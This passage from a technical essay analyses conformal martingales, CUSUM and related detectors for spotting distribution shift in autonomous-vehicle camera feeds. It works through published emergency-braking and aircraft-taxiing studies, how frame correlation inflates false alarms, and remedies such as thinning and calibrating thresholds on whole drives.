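The best $\varepsilon$ depends on the change. A small value wins more from tiny p-values but loses heavily on ordinary ones. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a p-value of 0.5 cuts the evidence to less than a fifth, whereas with $\varepsilon=0.9$ it costs under 4%. The simple mixture martingale avoids the choice by averaging over all the bets:

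$$M_n=\int_0^1 M_n^{\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon.$$

An average of fair bets is also fair, so Ville's inequality still holds for the mixture. After three p-values of 0.01, the mixture's value is about 165, which is higher than the value of the bet with $\varepsilon=0.5$.

### What normal driving does to the evidence

The average multiplier is 1 on normal frames, but the evidence nearly always shrinks. A few rare large wins keep the average up, while a typical run loses. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, the logarithm of the evidence changes on average by

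$$\log 0.5+0.5\approx-0.19$$

per frame. After 1,000 normal frames, or 50 seconds, it stands at about −193. A frame with a p-value of 0.01 adds $\log 5$, or 1.61, so about 120 such frames are needed just to get back to the starting point, and three more to reach 100. After an hour of normal driving, the alarm would take more than seven minutes.

The mixture loses much less. Normal frames wipe out the bold bets, but bets with $\varepsilon$ close to 1 lose hardly anything. Because these bets also win little, the recovery delay still grows during the drive, roughly as the square root of the elapsed time.

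Restarting the bet removes most of the problem. The multiplier $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$ is itself a probability density between 0 and 1, and the density of a uniform p-value is 1, so each multiplier is a likelihood ratio. Engineers can put its logarithm directly into CUSUM:

$$W_n=\max\big(0,\;W_{n-1}+\log(\varepsilon p_n^{\varepsilon-1})\big).$$

The CUSUM total never falls below zero, so evidence of a change doesn't first have to offset a negative total built up over normal frames. Using CUSUM means losing the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the p-values are independent and uniform, it instead guarantees an average of at least $e^b$ frames before a false alarm.

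Restarts can also keep the stricter limit, as in Song's scheme, which starts a new test at every frame. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, start a new bet at every frame instead and divide the initial unit of money among the bets in advance. The total is still a fair game that starts at 1, so Ville's inequality applies. A bet that starts after an hour gets only about one nine-millionth of the money, but a run of small p-values soon makes up for this.

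The table shows how many consecutive frames with p-values of 0.01 each detector needs on a typical drive with independent frames. The weighted restarts divide the money as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend.

| Detector | After 50 seconds of normal driving | After an hour | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power martingale, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 123 frames | about 8,600 frames (7 minutes) | At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm |
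| Mixture martingale | about 36 | about 320 (16 s) | The same |
| Weighted restarts, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 10 | 13 (0.65 s) | The same |
| CUSUM, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 9 | 9 (0.45 s) | Average run length of at least ten hours |

Detection delay with weighted restarts grows with the logarithm of the elapsed time, whereas CUSUM's delay does not depend on when the change occurs. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prove that a detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm can't avoid this growth, even if it is given the distributions before and after the change. For a car, the difference in delay is small, and either kind of restart is far better than a single martingale that runs for the whole drive.

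### A growing or a fixed reference set

In Vovk's original method, the monitor adds each frame to the reference set after ranking it. If it also breaks ties at random, the p-values of exchangeable frames are exactly independent and uniform. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package that includes a power martingale, associates this property with this ideal version of the method.

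A growing reference set is a poor choice for monitoring a learned component. If rain begins during a drive, rainy frames join the set and make later rainy frames look ordinary. If the drive begins in rain and the monitor has no earlier images, there is no change to detect, because the rainy frames are exchangeable with one another. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) demonstrates both failures in simulations with 50 martingales each. The martingales did not grow when the shift was present from the start, and only a small fraction detected a shift that came soon after the start, although that shift reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

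Cai and Koutsoukos keep the calibration set fixed, which prevents this contamination. But the p-values are then not independent, because they all depend on the same 2,040 images. If those images are slightly easier than usual, every p-value during the drive will tend to be too small.

On normal frames, the average of $-\log p$ should be 1, but by a rough calculation it is typically off by about 0.02 with 2,040 calibration images. This error is harmless with $\varepsilon=0.5$, because the log of the martingale still falls by about 0.18 per frame. But the mixture includes bets with $\varepsilon$ close to 1, which can grow with even a tiny bias. If the average is 1.022, the mixture passes 100 after about half an hour of normal driving. The difference it detects between the calibration set and the road is real, but is due only to sampling error.

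One remedy is to charge each bet for the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues use a multiplier from earlier work by Shaer and colleagues,

$$1+\kappa\big(\eta\,(p-\tfrac12)-|\eta|\,w\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size and direction of the bet, $w$ is the margin of error of the calibration ranks and $\kappa$ keeps the multiplier from becoming negative. The evidence grows in the long run only if p-values differ from one half by more than $w$ on average. For 2,040 images and 95% confidence, $w$ is 0.03. The price is that the detector will not respond to changes smaller than the margin, nor to changes that leave the average p-value at one half.

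Liu and colleagues choose the bets with a method from finance. They divide the money among cash, a bet on high p-values and a bet on low ones, and restart the investment at every observation. In their tests, which included artificially corrupted photographs, the detector needed no tuning and found shifts that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations two to five times faster than earlier methods. It requires a lot of computation, which grows as $T^2\log T$ for $T$ observations.

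*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) deals with the dependence exactly instead of allowing a margin for it. The distribution of the next rank, given all the earlier ranks, has a simple formula. The $m$ calibration scores divide the number line into $m+1$ gaps. If $N_j$ of the first $n$ frames fell into gap $j$, the next normal frame falls there with probability

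$$\frac{N_j+1}{m+n+1}.$$

This follows from exchangeability, because the next score is equally likely to take any of the $m+n+1$ places among the scores so far, and $N_j+1$ of those places lie in gap $j$. A monitor can then place fair bets against these probabilities instead of using equal probabilities for every gap.

### The emergency-braking study

Cai and Koutsoukos's study combined these ideas with the two image scores from the previous section.

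Their autoencoder detector makes $N$ slightly different reconstructions of each frame by drawing $N$ random codes from the encoder's distribution. It computes a reconstruction error and a p-value for each, then combines the $N$ p-values in a mixture martingale. The martingale starts again at the next frame, so it measures how unusual one frame is. A form of CUSUM accumulates its logarithm over time:

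$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+\log M_{t-1}-\delta\big).$$

The constant $\delta$ stops the total from gradually rising on normal frames, and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. As written, the formula uses the previous frame's martingale, so each frame affects the total one frame late.

The support vector detector (SVDD) produces one p-value per frame, combines the p-values of the last $N$ frames in a mixture martingale, and raises an alarm when its logarithm exceeds $\tau$. It does not need a CUSUM because the window already discards old frames. At the start of a drive, random p-values fill the window.

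Cai and Koutsoukos tested both detectors on 200 simulated braking drives like the two described earlier. The rain setting began between 0 and 10, rose at a constant rate, and levelled off 4.5 to 5.5 seconds into the drive. It stayed within the training range, below 20, in 108 drives and went beyond it in the other 92. Each simulation stopped at the first alarm. Neither detector, at any of its own settings, missed any of the 92 drives that went beyond the training range.

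| Detector | $N$ | Other settings | False alarms in 108 normal drives | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | $\delta=5$, $\tau=42$ | 2 | 17.91 frames (0.90 s) |
| Autoencoder | 5 | $\delta=5$, $\tau=49$ | 0 | 19.84 (0.99 s) |
| Autoencoder | 10 | $\delta=6$, $\tau=156$ | 0 | 18.65 (0.93 s) |
| Autoencoder | 10 | $\delta=10$, $\tau=106$ | 0 | 19.30 (0.97 s) |
| Autoencoder | 20 | $\delta=16$, $\tau=250$ | 2 | 17.63 (0.88 s) |
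| Autoencoder | 20 | $\delta=18$, $\tau=240$ | 0 | 18.46 (0.92 s) |
| SVDD | 5 | $\tau=8$ | 2 | 15.12 (0.76 s) |
| SVDD | 5 | $\tau=9$ | 1 | 20.85 (1.04 s) |
| SVDD | 10 | $\tau=12$ | 1 | 14.38 (0.72 s) |
| SVDD | 10 | $\tau=14$ | 0 | 17.78 (0.89 s) |
| SVDD | 20 | $\tau=16$ | 1 | 12.02 (0.60 s) |
| SVDD | 20 | $\tau=17$ | 0 | 13.29 (0.66 s) |

Cai and Koutsoukos describe the delays as shorter than 20 frames, or one second, which is true of every setting but one. The SVDD detector with a window of 20 frames has the best combination of delay and false alarms. The longest window gives the shortest delay, which makes sense because the rain built up gradually and a longer window can combine more of the weak evidence from the early frames.

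During a delay of 18 frames, the rain setting rose by 2 to 9 points, depending on how fast the rain was increasing. The typical alarm therefore came when the setting was in the twenties, soon after the rain left the training range.

These are good results for a first study, but the samples are small. There were no false alarms in 108 drives and no misses in 92, so at 95% confidence the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7% of drives, and the true miss rate as high as 3.2%.

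#### How they chose the thresholds

Cai and Koutsoukos used "a simple search" to find values of $\delta$ and $\tau$ that kept the average delay under 25 frames, rather than using Ville's inequality to set the thresholds. The false-alarm rates in the table are therefore measurements, which the theory does not guarantee. They mention no separate drives for this search, so they probably tuned the detectors on the same 200 drives they used for evaluation. If so, results on new drives would probably be somewhat worse.

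The thresholds are also strangely high. If the p-values were independent and uniform, an autoencoder detector with $\tau=42$ would have an average run length of at least $e^{42}$ frames, or nearly three billion years of driving. But it raised false alarms in two of 108 drives that lasted about seven seconds each. Under the same assumption, the SVDD detector with $N=20$ and $\tau=16$ should have had less than a 1 in 500 chance of raising any false alarm in the 108 drives, but it raised one. Dependence between the p-values contributes to this discrepancy, and p-values of zero may have contributed too.

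#### Are several reconstructions independent evidence?

For the SVDD detector, Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that successive frames are correlated and that independence isn't guaranteed. For the autoencoder, they claim that the $N$ reconstructions of one frame are exchangeable and that their p-values are therefore independent and uniform.

The first half of the claim is true, since the random codes all come from the same distribution and their order doesn't matter. But it doesn't follow that the p-values are independent. That would also require the reconstruction errors to be exchangeable with the calibration scores, which come from different images. The $N$ errors all come from one image, so if it contains a lot of foliage that the network reproduces badly, all $N$ errors will be high and all $N$ p-values low.

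In the extreme case, the reconstructions are so similar that all ten p-values are the same, and the detector counts the same evidence ten times. In one normal frame in 20, all ten p-values are then 0.05 or less, and the mixture martingale reaches at least 2,100. In one normal frame in 100, they are 0.01 or less, and it reaches at least 180 million. With independent p-values, the martingale would reach 2,100 in at most one normal frame in 2,100.

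Real reconstructions differ a little, so the effect will be weaker than this, but drawing more codes still can't turn one frame into several observations and at most averages out the randomness in the coding. Consistent with this, the delays for 5, 10 and 20 reconstructions differ by less than a tenth of a second at equal numbers of false alarms.

#### Execution time

The study ran on a desktop computer with an RTX 2080 graphics card. The distance estimator took a median of 3.9 ms per frame, and a new frame arrived every 50 ms.

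| Detector | Median time per frame |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 5 reconstructions | 18.7 ms |
| Autoencoder, 10 reconstructions | 37.4 ms |
| Autoencoder, 20 reconstructions | 75.2 ms |
| SVDD, any window length | 2.2 ms |

Cai and Koutsoukos conclude that both methods run in real time, but the autoencoder with 20 reconstructions falls further behind with every frame. In their example of a rainy drive, the rain left the training range at frame 40. To raise an alarm 18 frames later, the monitor would have to process 58 frames. This takes about 4.4 seconds, whereas frame 58 arrives after 2.9 seconds, so the delay would be about 2.4 seconds instead of 0.9. Counted in frames, 20 reconstructions detect the change sooner than five do at the same number of false alarms, but by at most 1.4 frames (0.07 seconds), far less than the 1.5 seconds that the slow computation adds.

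### Guessing which image is newer

Luo and colleagues bet on whether their network correctly guesses the more recent of two images, instead of on conformal p-values.

To train the network, they divide past images into an older set, a more recent set and a held-back set. The network learns from pairs of one older and one more recent image. When a new observation arrives, the detector pairs it with a random image from the held-back set, and the network makes its prediction. The new image joins the recent set only after this prediction. Further training on it then lets the network learn about a change that nobody anticipated.

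If the observations are exchangeable, the two images are equally likely to have come in either order. The network gives the same answer for both orders, so its guess is right half the time.

The detector bets on correct guesses. If $S_n$ of the first $n$ guesses are correct, the evidence is

$$M_n=\frac{e^{S_n}}{\big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12 e\big)^n}.$$

A correct guess multiplies the evidence by $2e/(1+e)$, or about 1.46, and a wrong one by $2/(1+e)$, or about 0.54. These average to 1, as a fair bet requires. The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 100. Twelve correct guesses in a row give about 95 and thirteen give about 140, so an alarm needs at least 13 correct guesses. With one mistake, it needs 14 correct guesses out of 15.

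The evidence grows in the long run only if more than 62% of guesses are correct. A network that was right 60% of the time would have found a real change, but the evidence would still shrink. These multipliers are best for a network that is right 73% of the time. With a larger bet, the evidence could reach 100 sooner, but each mistake would lose more of it. Choosing the size of the bet is similar to choosing the assumed shift in CUSUM.

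Luo and colleagues' proof that the evidence is a martingale has a gap, because it only requires the guesses to be exchangeable and each to be right half the time. If one coin toss decided whether all the guesses were right or all were wrong, both conditions would hold, yet the detector would raise a false alarm half the time. Each guess must have an even chance of being right given all the earlier results. This holds if the detector uses each held-back image only once, but if it reuses them, a few unusual images could affect many guesses. The effect seems to be small in practice. In 300 trials without a change, the detector raised two false alarms (0.67%), below the promised limit of 1%.

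The main experiment used a flight simulator in which an aircraft used a camera to taxi along a runway. Each of 1,000 episodes supplied one image. Images from the morning and afternoon served as past data, and the evening images arrived in order as the light faded. The aircraft consistently failed to complete the taxi run after about 6:20 pm. For comparison, Luo and colleagues ran a conformal martingale that scored each image by its distance to the nearest earlier image, using either the original pixels or features from a pretrained network.

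| Detector | Average number of episodes before the alarm | Missed in 100 trials | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency classifier | 14.45 | 0 | 5:12 pm |
| Conformal martingale, pixels | 161.18 | 34 | 7:25 pm |
| Conformal martingale, pretrained features | 37.44 | 1 | 5:30 pm |

An average of 14.45 is so close to the minimum of 13 that the network must have been right almost every time, starting with the first evening images. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, which uses the same formula, reports a similar average of 14.92 for images with added sensor noise. When Luo and colleagues tilted the camera, the alarm took 21.8 episodes on average.

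Pretrained features account for much of the improvement over the pixel version, and on small photographs the conformal martingale that used them sometimes did better than the recency classifier. After JPEG compression of CIFAR-10 images, this martingale needed 36 images to detect the change, and the recency classifier needed 316. The compressed images look almost the same as the originals, so a small network that learns from scratch takes a long time to find the difference.

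Since each guess uses a whole episode, the detector suits a fleet of cars better than a single car. If 100 cars each contributed one image per drive, a fleet operator could collect 13 observations within minutes and detect a change in the images caused by a new kind of road surface or a faulty batch of cameras.

### What the 2026 optimality result proves

For two decades, research on conformal martingales concentrated on avoiding false alarms and studied detection speed mostly through simulations. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show how slow the standard methods can be and construct a detector that is, in a particular sense, as fast as possible.

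They give examples in which the delay of a single martingale grows in proportion to the time before the change. In one, the bet exactly matches the new distribution, yet when the time before the change is long, the delay is almost certain to exceed about 9% of it. After an hour of normal driving, this would be more than five minutes.

Conformal CUSUM can also be slow, for a different reason, when it uses a mixture of bets. With a single well-chosen bet, as in the table above, it discards the past completely, but in a mixture the normal frames have already moved most of the money to the bets that lost least. If those bets are wrong for the change, the useful ones start with almost nothing. In the worst examples, the delay grows at least as fast as the square root of the required average run length. The new detector avoids this by restarting the whole mixture at every frame with its original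 shares.

Let $T$ be the number of normal observations before the change, and $D$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. The main theorems give a delay of about

$$\frac{\log T}{D}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{\log \mathrm{ARL}}{D}.$$

The first result applies when the detector limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the second when it guarantees an average run length. The second matches the delay of a CUSUM that is given both distributions, although the new detector is given neither. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove that no detector can do better asymptotically under the corresponding constraint. For the second result, that constraint includes a limit on early false alarms as well as the average run length.

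The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The observations are independent, with one abrupt change from one fixed distribution to another.
- The divergence $D$ is positive and finite. This excludes changes that produce images which were impossible before.
- The change comes late. The results describe the limit as $T$ grows, and for a guaranteed average run length, $T$ must also be much shorter than that run length.

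The last assumption is unavoidable without a reference sample. If a stream turns rainy after 50 frames, only those 50 frames distinguish it from a stream that was rainy throughout. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if $T$ stays fixed, any detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to $\alpha$ will detect some changes with probability barely more than $\alpha$, however long it runs. Engineers could get around this limit by placing the 2,040 calibration images at the start of the stream, so that even rain at the first frame of the drive would follow 2,040 normal observations.

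The result for images also depends on a code that gives every possible image its own number, because the detector needs a single number for each image and the theorem requires that no information be lost. Such codes exist, but they scatter similar images all over the number line. The detector is meant to overcome this by learning from a histogram of recent ranks which ranks have become more common. However, the prescribed formula gives the histogram only one bar until the stream is more than about $10^{111}$ frames long, and the detector can learn nothing from a single bar. Engineers could use more bars without losing the false-alarm guarantee, but they would then need a new proof of the delay. For a real camera, a good image score matters far more than this kind of optimality.

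The simulations test a simpler version without the learned histogram. Each observation is a single number drawn from a normal distribution whose mean rises by 1.2 standard deviations, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 5%. The table compares weighted restarts with a single martingale that runs from the start, with 50 trials per row.

| Normal observations before the change | Restarts: share detected | Restarts: median delay | Single martingale: share detected |
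|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 28% | not detected in time | 0% |
| 500 | 68% | 37.5 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 37 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 34.5 | 0% |

Each trial continued after the change for five times as long as the normal period. Restarting helps a great deal, but the detectors with restarts still missed most of the changes that came after only 250 normal observations, because the growing reference set soon filled with observations from after the change. For 2,000 normal observations, $\log T/D$ is about 11, less than a third of the measured delay. The formula describes how the delay grows but is too inaccurate to predict the delay on a particular drive.

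## Correlated frames and short windows

The guarantees in the last two sections assume that normal frames are independent, or at least exchangeable, but at 20 frames a second they are neither. If a row of trees makes one frame score slightly high, the next frame will too, because it shows the same trees from about a metre further on. A detector that treats the second frame as independent evidence counts the effect of the trees twice.

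### How much 20 frames are worth

The simplest model of this is first-order correlation, in which each score is a fraction $\rho$ of the previous one plus fresh noise:

$$X_n=\rho X_{n-1}+\varepsilon_n.$$

Scores $k$ frames apart then have correlation $\rho^k$. The variance of a sum of $n$ scores, each with variance 1, is

$$n\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\rho^k\right]\approx n\,\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

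where the approximation holds for large $n$. With $\rho=0.9$ the last fraction is 19, so a long sum has 19 times the variance it would have if the frames were independent. For only 20 frames the factor is about 11, which makes their average as precise as that of 1.8 independent frames.

The value 0.9 is only an illustration. It implies that the correlation falls to 0.1 after 22 frames, or 1.1 seconds. Driving through a tunnel or along a tree-lined street takes much longer than that, so real scores may well be more strongly correlated.

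### A normal drive with correlated scores

The CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation, with a threshold of 13.49, had an average run length of about 64 hours on independent frames. With $\rho=0.9$ and everything else unchanged, a rough calculation gives an average run length of about 200 frames, or ten seconds.

The run length falls sharply because it now grows like $e^{b/19}$ instead of $e^b$. Several high scores in a row are more likely when frames are correlated, since one high score tends to be followed by others. To restore a rate of one false alarm in ten hours, the engineers would have to raise the threshold to roughly 160. The average delay for a shift of one standard deviation would then be about 17 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for independent frames.

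A conformal martingale fails in the same way. Suppose, for simplicity, that each p-value lasts for ten frames. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the evidence is multiplied by $(0.5/\sqrt p)^{10}$ over that time, so a p-value just under 0.1 raises it from 1 to 100. This happens in about one in ten half-seconds of normal driving, although Ville's inequality is supposed to limit the chance to 1% for the whole drive. The CUSUM version, with its threshold set for an average of ten hours between false alarms, would raise one at least once every half minute on average.

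### Replacing the martingale

An e-detector offers a weaker guarantee than the martingale. It starts a new bet at every observation and combines the bets, either by adding them up, as Shiryaev–Roberts does, or by taking the largest, as CUSUM does. It guarantees a minimum average run length before a false alarm, but only if the bets are fair.

In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) monitored models that forecast weather, electricity and traffic data 96 steps ahead. Their original monitor converted each forecast's error into a conformal p-value and fed it to a mixture martingale. At most 5% of unchanged streams should ever have reached its threshold of 20. In an artificial experiment, they varied only whether successive forecasts shared their data. A standard version of the martingale reached 20 in two or three of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh noise, but in 58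 or 59 when consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values, as real ones do.

They then fed the p-values from 405 runs without injected faults to two e-detectors. Both raised alarms in every run at thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. At 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised a median of 320 alarms per run in the main group of runs, compared with the one to five that a rough calculation would predict. On independent p-values, the same detectors stayed within the expected numbers, so the excess alarms came from the p-values themselves, and no other way of combining them could have fixed the problem.

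The 405 runs come from only five data streams, and the data don't resemble driving. Observations are ten minutes to an hour apart, and the monitored models keep adapting, whereas the network considered here has fixed weights during the drive. However, false alarms also occurred without adaptation, as the unadapted models' errors took the martingale past its threshold in all 45 runs.

The mechanism does carry over to cars, because many monitors compute their signal from overlapping windows. If each value of the signal is a sum over the last 16 frames, it shares 15 of them with the previous value. Even if the frames were independent, neighbouring values would have a correlation of 15/16, and the variance of a long sum of values would be 16 times as large as for independent values.

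### What each remedy costs

The crudest remedy is thinning, in which engineers could keep only every 22nd frame to reduce the correlation between neighbours to 0.1 in the example. For a shift of one standard deviation, CUSUM then needs about 21 kept frames, or 23 seconds. This is not much worse than the 17 seconds above, since the discarded frames held little information. Thinning is least suitable when the change is obvious. A shift of six standard deviations would be detectable on the first frame, but with thinning the detector waits half a second on average for the next kept frame.

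Han and colleagues thinned their scores so that no two forecasts overlapped. On saved scores, the share of sequences that crossed the threshold fell from 63–67% to 3–4%. In live runs, the share with at least one false alarm fell from 100% to about a quarter. Much of that improvement came from checking 96 times less often, since alarms per check fell by only 42% under one feedback schedule and 17% under another. When they injected a lasting change, a detector using thinned scores took a median of 405 to 501 steps to find it, which would be 20 to 25 seconds if those steps were camera frames.

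Cai and Koutsoukos instead keep every frame and treat those in a short window as exchangeable. These frames look alike, so they may be nearly exchangeable with one another. However, the p-values compare them with calibration images from other drives, so ten frames of the same trees will all rank high together. The approach adds no delay, but it loses the guarantee for the threshold.

A third option is to model the dependence and monitor only what the previous frame does not predict, $X_n-0.9X_{n-1}$ in the example. These remainders are independent, so CUSUM's guarantee holds again. The effect on the delay depends on the kind of change:

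- A sudden lasting shift of one standard deviation contributes 2.6 to the evidence at the first frame but only 0.026 at each later one. Reaching 13.49 takes about 410 frames, or 21 seconds.
- A sudden shift of three standard deviations contributes 24 at the first frame on average, so the alarm usually comes at once. A jump stands out clearly against a signal that normally moves smoothly.

Predicting each frame from the previous one and monitoring the residuals works better for a cracked lens than for slowly thickening rain. It also requires an accurate model. If the engineers assume a correlation of 0.8 between consecutive frames when the real one is 0.9, the residuals have a long-run variance about twice what the model predicts, and false alarms come minutes apart instead of hours. A normal drive also contains jumps that a simple model would not predict, such as when the car leaves a tunnel.

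The dependence is hard to estimate from data. Han and colleagues used the first 6,000 scores of each run, or five minutes of video, to set a CUSUM threshold by two standard methods for correlated data. They checked both methods on independent data, where the false-alarm rate should have been about 5%. One method gave rates of 34% and 62% at its longer settings, and the other gave 25% and 43%.

Calibrating on whole drives avoids having to model the correlation between frames. Engineers run the finished detector on $N$ normal drives that they have used for nothing else, record the highest value its statistic reaches in each, and set the threshold at the largest of these values. If the next normal drive is exchangeable with the $N$ recorded ones, the chance that its statistic exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is at most $1/(N+1)$, however strongly its frames are correlated. With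 99 recorded drives, the bound is 1%.

The maximum used to calibrate the threshold has to come from the same search that the detector performs on the road. In Song's simulated sequences of 120 independent observations, a threshold that gave about 5% false alarms at one fixed moment gave 30% to 51% when applied to the highest value over 73 possible moments. Calibrating on the highest values brought the rate back to between 4% and 6%.

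The drawback is that each drive now counts as one observation, so a million frames from nine drives support a limit of 10% at best. The 1% for 99 drives is also an average over possible sets of calibration drives, and about one set in 20 would give a threshold with a real false-alarm rate above 3%. The new drive must also be of the same kind as the old ones, so calibration on short city trips gives little information about false alarms on a four-hour motorway drive. Still, this seems the most practical remedy for a single car, because the detector can use every frame and raise an alarm mid-drive.

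A further step is to treat each drive as a single observation in the test, as Luo and colleagues did with their taxiing aircraft. Correlation within a drive then no longer matters, but the detector can't find a change within a drive. Song gives a medical parallel in which each patient has a record of repeated measurements. Shuffling whole records can test whether successive patients differ, but not whether something changed partway through each record, because the order inside the records stays the same.

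### The limits of a short window

Even with perfectly exchangeable frames, a short window can provide only so much evidence. Consider a permutation test that compares the last five scores with the five before them. It computes the difference between the two averages, then repeats the calculation for every other way of dividing the ten scores into two groups of five. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one. There are

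$$\binom{10}{5}=252$$

divisions, so the p-value can never be lower than 1/252, or about 0.004. A camera that went completely black would get the same p-value as a modest shift that happened to put all five new scores above the old ones.

A monitor that tested at every frame and raised an alarm only at this lowest p-value would still produce about 290 false alarms an hour. Limiting false alarms to one in ten hours requires at least 720,000 possible divisions of the frames. Comparing 11 frames with 11 gives only 705,432, so the smallest adequate test compares 12 with 12 and needs 1.2 seconds of video. Sampling the divisions at random doesn't help, because with 199 random shuffles, the number Song uses in one experiment, the lowest possible p-value is 1/200.

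Comparing the five frames with 2,040 calibration images removes this limit, because the number of possible divisions becomes very large. Correlation between frames is still a severe problem for permutation tests. If the car drives steadily out of the shade, the brightness may rise in each of ten consecutive frames. The last five frames are then all brighter than the first five, so the p-value is as low as possible, even though the stretch of road is ordinary.

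Song measured this effect on sequences of 120 observations whose correlation of 0.5 was much weaker than in the example above. Shuffling single observations gave false alarms in 488 of 1,000 unchanged sequences. He then shuffled blocks of consecutive observations, which keeps the dependence inside each block. To measure detection, he raised the mean by 0.85 standard deviations halfway through the sequence.

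| What the test shuffles | False alarms without a change | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Single observations | 48.8% | 94.8% |
| Blocks of 5 | 10.4% | 70.4% |
| Blocks of 10 | 7.3% | 56.2% |
| Blocks of 15 | 5.5% | 40.6% |
| Blocks of 20 | 4.5% | 22.0% |

The false alarm rate comes close to the intended 5% only with blocks of 15 or 20 frames, and at those sizes the test misses most of the changes. Blocks of 20 leave only six blocks to rearrange.

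A longer window can detect smaller shifts, but it helps much less when frames are correlated. The next table gives the shift that a window average would detect half the time once the window contains only changed frames. The values are for a known normal mean and a threshold that gives one false alarm per 720,000 tests.

| Window | Time to fill | Independent frames | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
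| 5 frames | 0.25 s | 2.1 standard deviations | 4.3 |
| 20 | 1 s | 1.05 | 3.5 |
| 80 | 4 s | 0.52 | 2.1 |
| 320 | 16 s | 0.26 | 1.1 |

Lengthening the window from 5 to 20 frames, an extra 0.75 seconds, halves the smallest detectable shift if the frames are independent, but reduces it by only a fifth if they are correlated. Designers who choose a window length from the textbook formula, which assumes independence, will therefore greatly overestimate the window's sensitivity.

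### Looking for unusual motion

The similarity of neighbouring frames is also informative, since a working camera on a moving car produces frames in a plausible order. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Motion Detection and Localization in Autonomous CPS*, Feng and Easwaran (2021) monitor the motion between frames instead of the pictures. Their detector first computes optical flow, an estimate of the speed and direction of each part of the image. This discards colours and textures, which they regard as mostly noise for avoiding collisions.

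A variational autoencoder then compresses each flow map into a code of 24 numbers. The score measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard normal distribution. The detector converts the scores into conformal p-values and combines the p-values from ten frames in a mixture martingale. It reports an unusual event when the logarithm of the martingale stays above 3 for at least ten frames.

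The test used 300 episodes of 60 frames each from SYNTHIA, a collection of simulated drives. The unusual events included rain, crashes, dangerous tailgating, and cars or pedestrians that suddenly entered the lane. Feng and Easwaran rebuilt two earlier detectors with the same network structure and tuned a threshold for each.

| Detector | Unusual episodes detected | False alarms in normal episodes |
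|---|---|---|
| Optical flow | 95.8% | 6.3% |
| Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder method | 88.4% | 68.5% |
| An autoencoder method by Ramakrishna and colleagues | 95.8% | 38.7% |

These rates fit 189 unusual episodes and 111 normal ones, which would mean seven false alarms for the new detector and 76 for Cai and Koutsoukos's. That is a large improvement, but seven false alarms in 111 clips of 60 frames is still about one every 950 frames. A logarithm of 3 corresponds to evidence of 20, which a fair martingale reaches with a probability of at most 5%. If all ten frames had the same p-value, the evidence would reach 20 about 11% of the time. Requiring ten frames above the threshold removes some of these false alarms but adds at least ten frames to the delay. The detector takes 126 ms per decision on an ordinary processor, so it would need faster hardware to keep up with 20 frames a second.

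### Predicting how someone rearranged the frames

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) uses frame order without computing motion explicitly. It applies one of five randomly chosen transformations to a window of 16 frames: doubling the speed by skipping frames, shuffling the frames, reversing them all, reversing only the second half, or leaving them unchanged. A neural network trained on normal windows then predicts which transformation was applied. The network predicts well on familiar driving but makes more mistakes on unfamiliar driving, so its prediction loss serves as the nonconformity score.

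The frozen camera shows why this works. If all 16 frames are the same image, every transformation produces the same window, so the network cannot distinguish the transformations, and its average loss over the five cannot be lower than $\log 5$, or 1.61. But a car waiting at a red light produces nearly the same kind of window, so the normal drives need to include such stops.

To reduce the role of chance, CODiT repeats the procedure with 20 random transformations of each window and gets 20 p-values. It combines them by Fisher's method, which uses

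$$-2\sum_{k=1}^{20}\log p_k.$$

If the p-values are independent and uniform, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 40 degrees of freedom, so it can be converted into one overall p-value.

Kaur and colleagues account for correlation between frames by putting only one randomly chosen window from each drive in each calibration set, which makes the windows in a set independent. In the simulator experiments, this leaves only 13 windows per set. A single p-value therefore can't be lower than 1/14, or about 0.07, and stronger evidence has to come from combining several p-values.

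That step has the same weakness as Cai and Koutsoukos's repeated reconstructions, because all 20 p-values describe one window. If they were always equal, one normal window in 14 would get a combined p-value of about 0.00000008. The p-values from real transformations vary more. With five p-values and a larger calibration set, the measured false-alarm rate matched the intended rate on average when the intended rate was 5% or higher. This is reassuring for everyday thresholds, but it doesn't show whether the rates also match at one in a million.

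The main test used simulated drives in which image-editing software gradually added bad weather. The table gives the AUROC for single windows, with the average number of windows before detection in brackets.

| Change | Cai and Koutsoukos | β-VAE | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.520 (33.1) | 0.410 (19.7) | 0.861 (5.4) | 0.997 (0) |
| Snow | 0.532 (none given) | 0.975 (0.3) | 0.959 (0) | 0.967 (0) |
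| Night | 0.509 (72.8) | 0.956 (4.1) | 0.751 (85.4) | 0.989 (1.4) |

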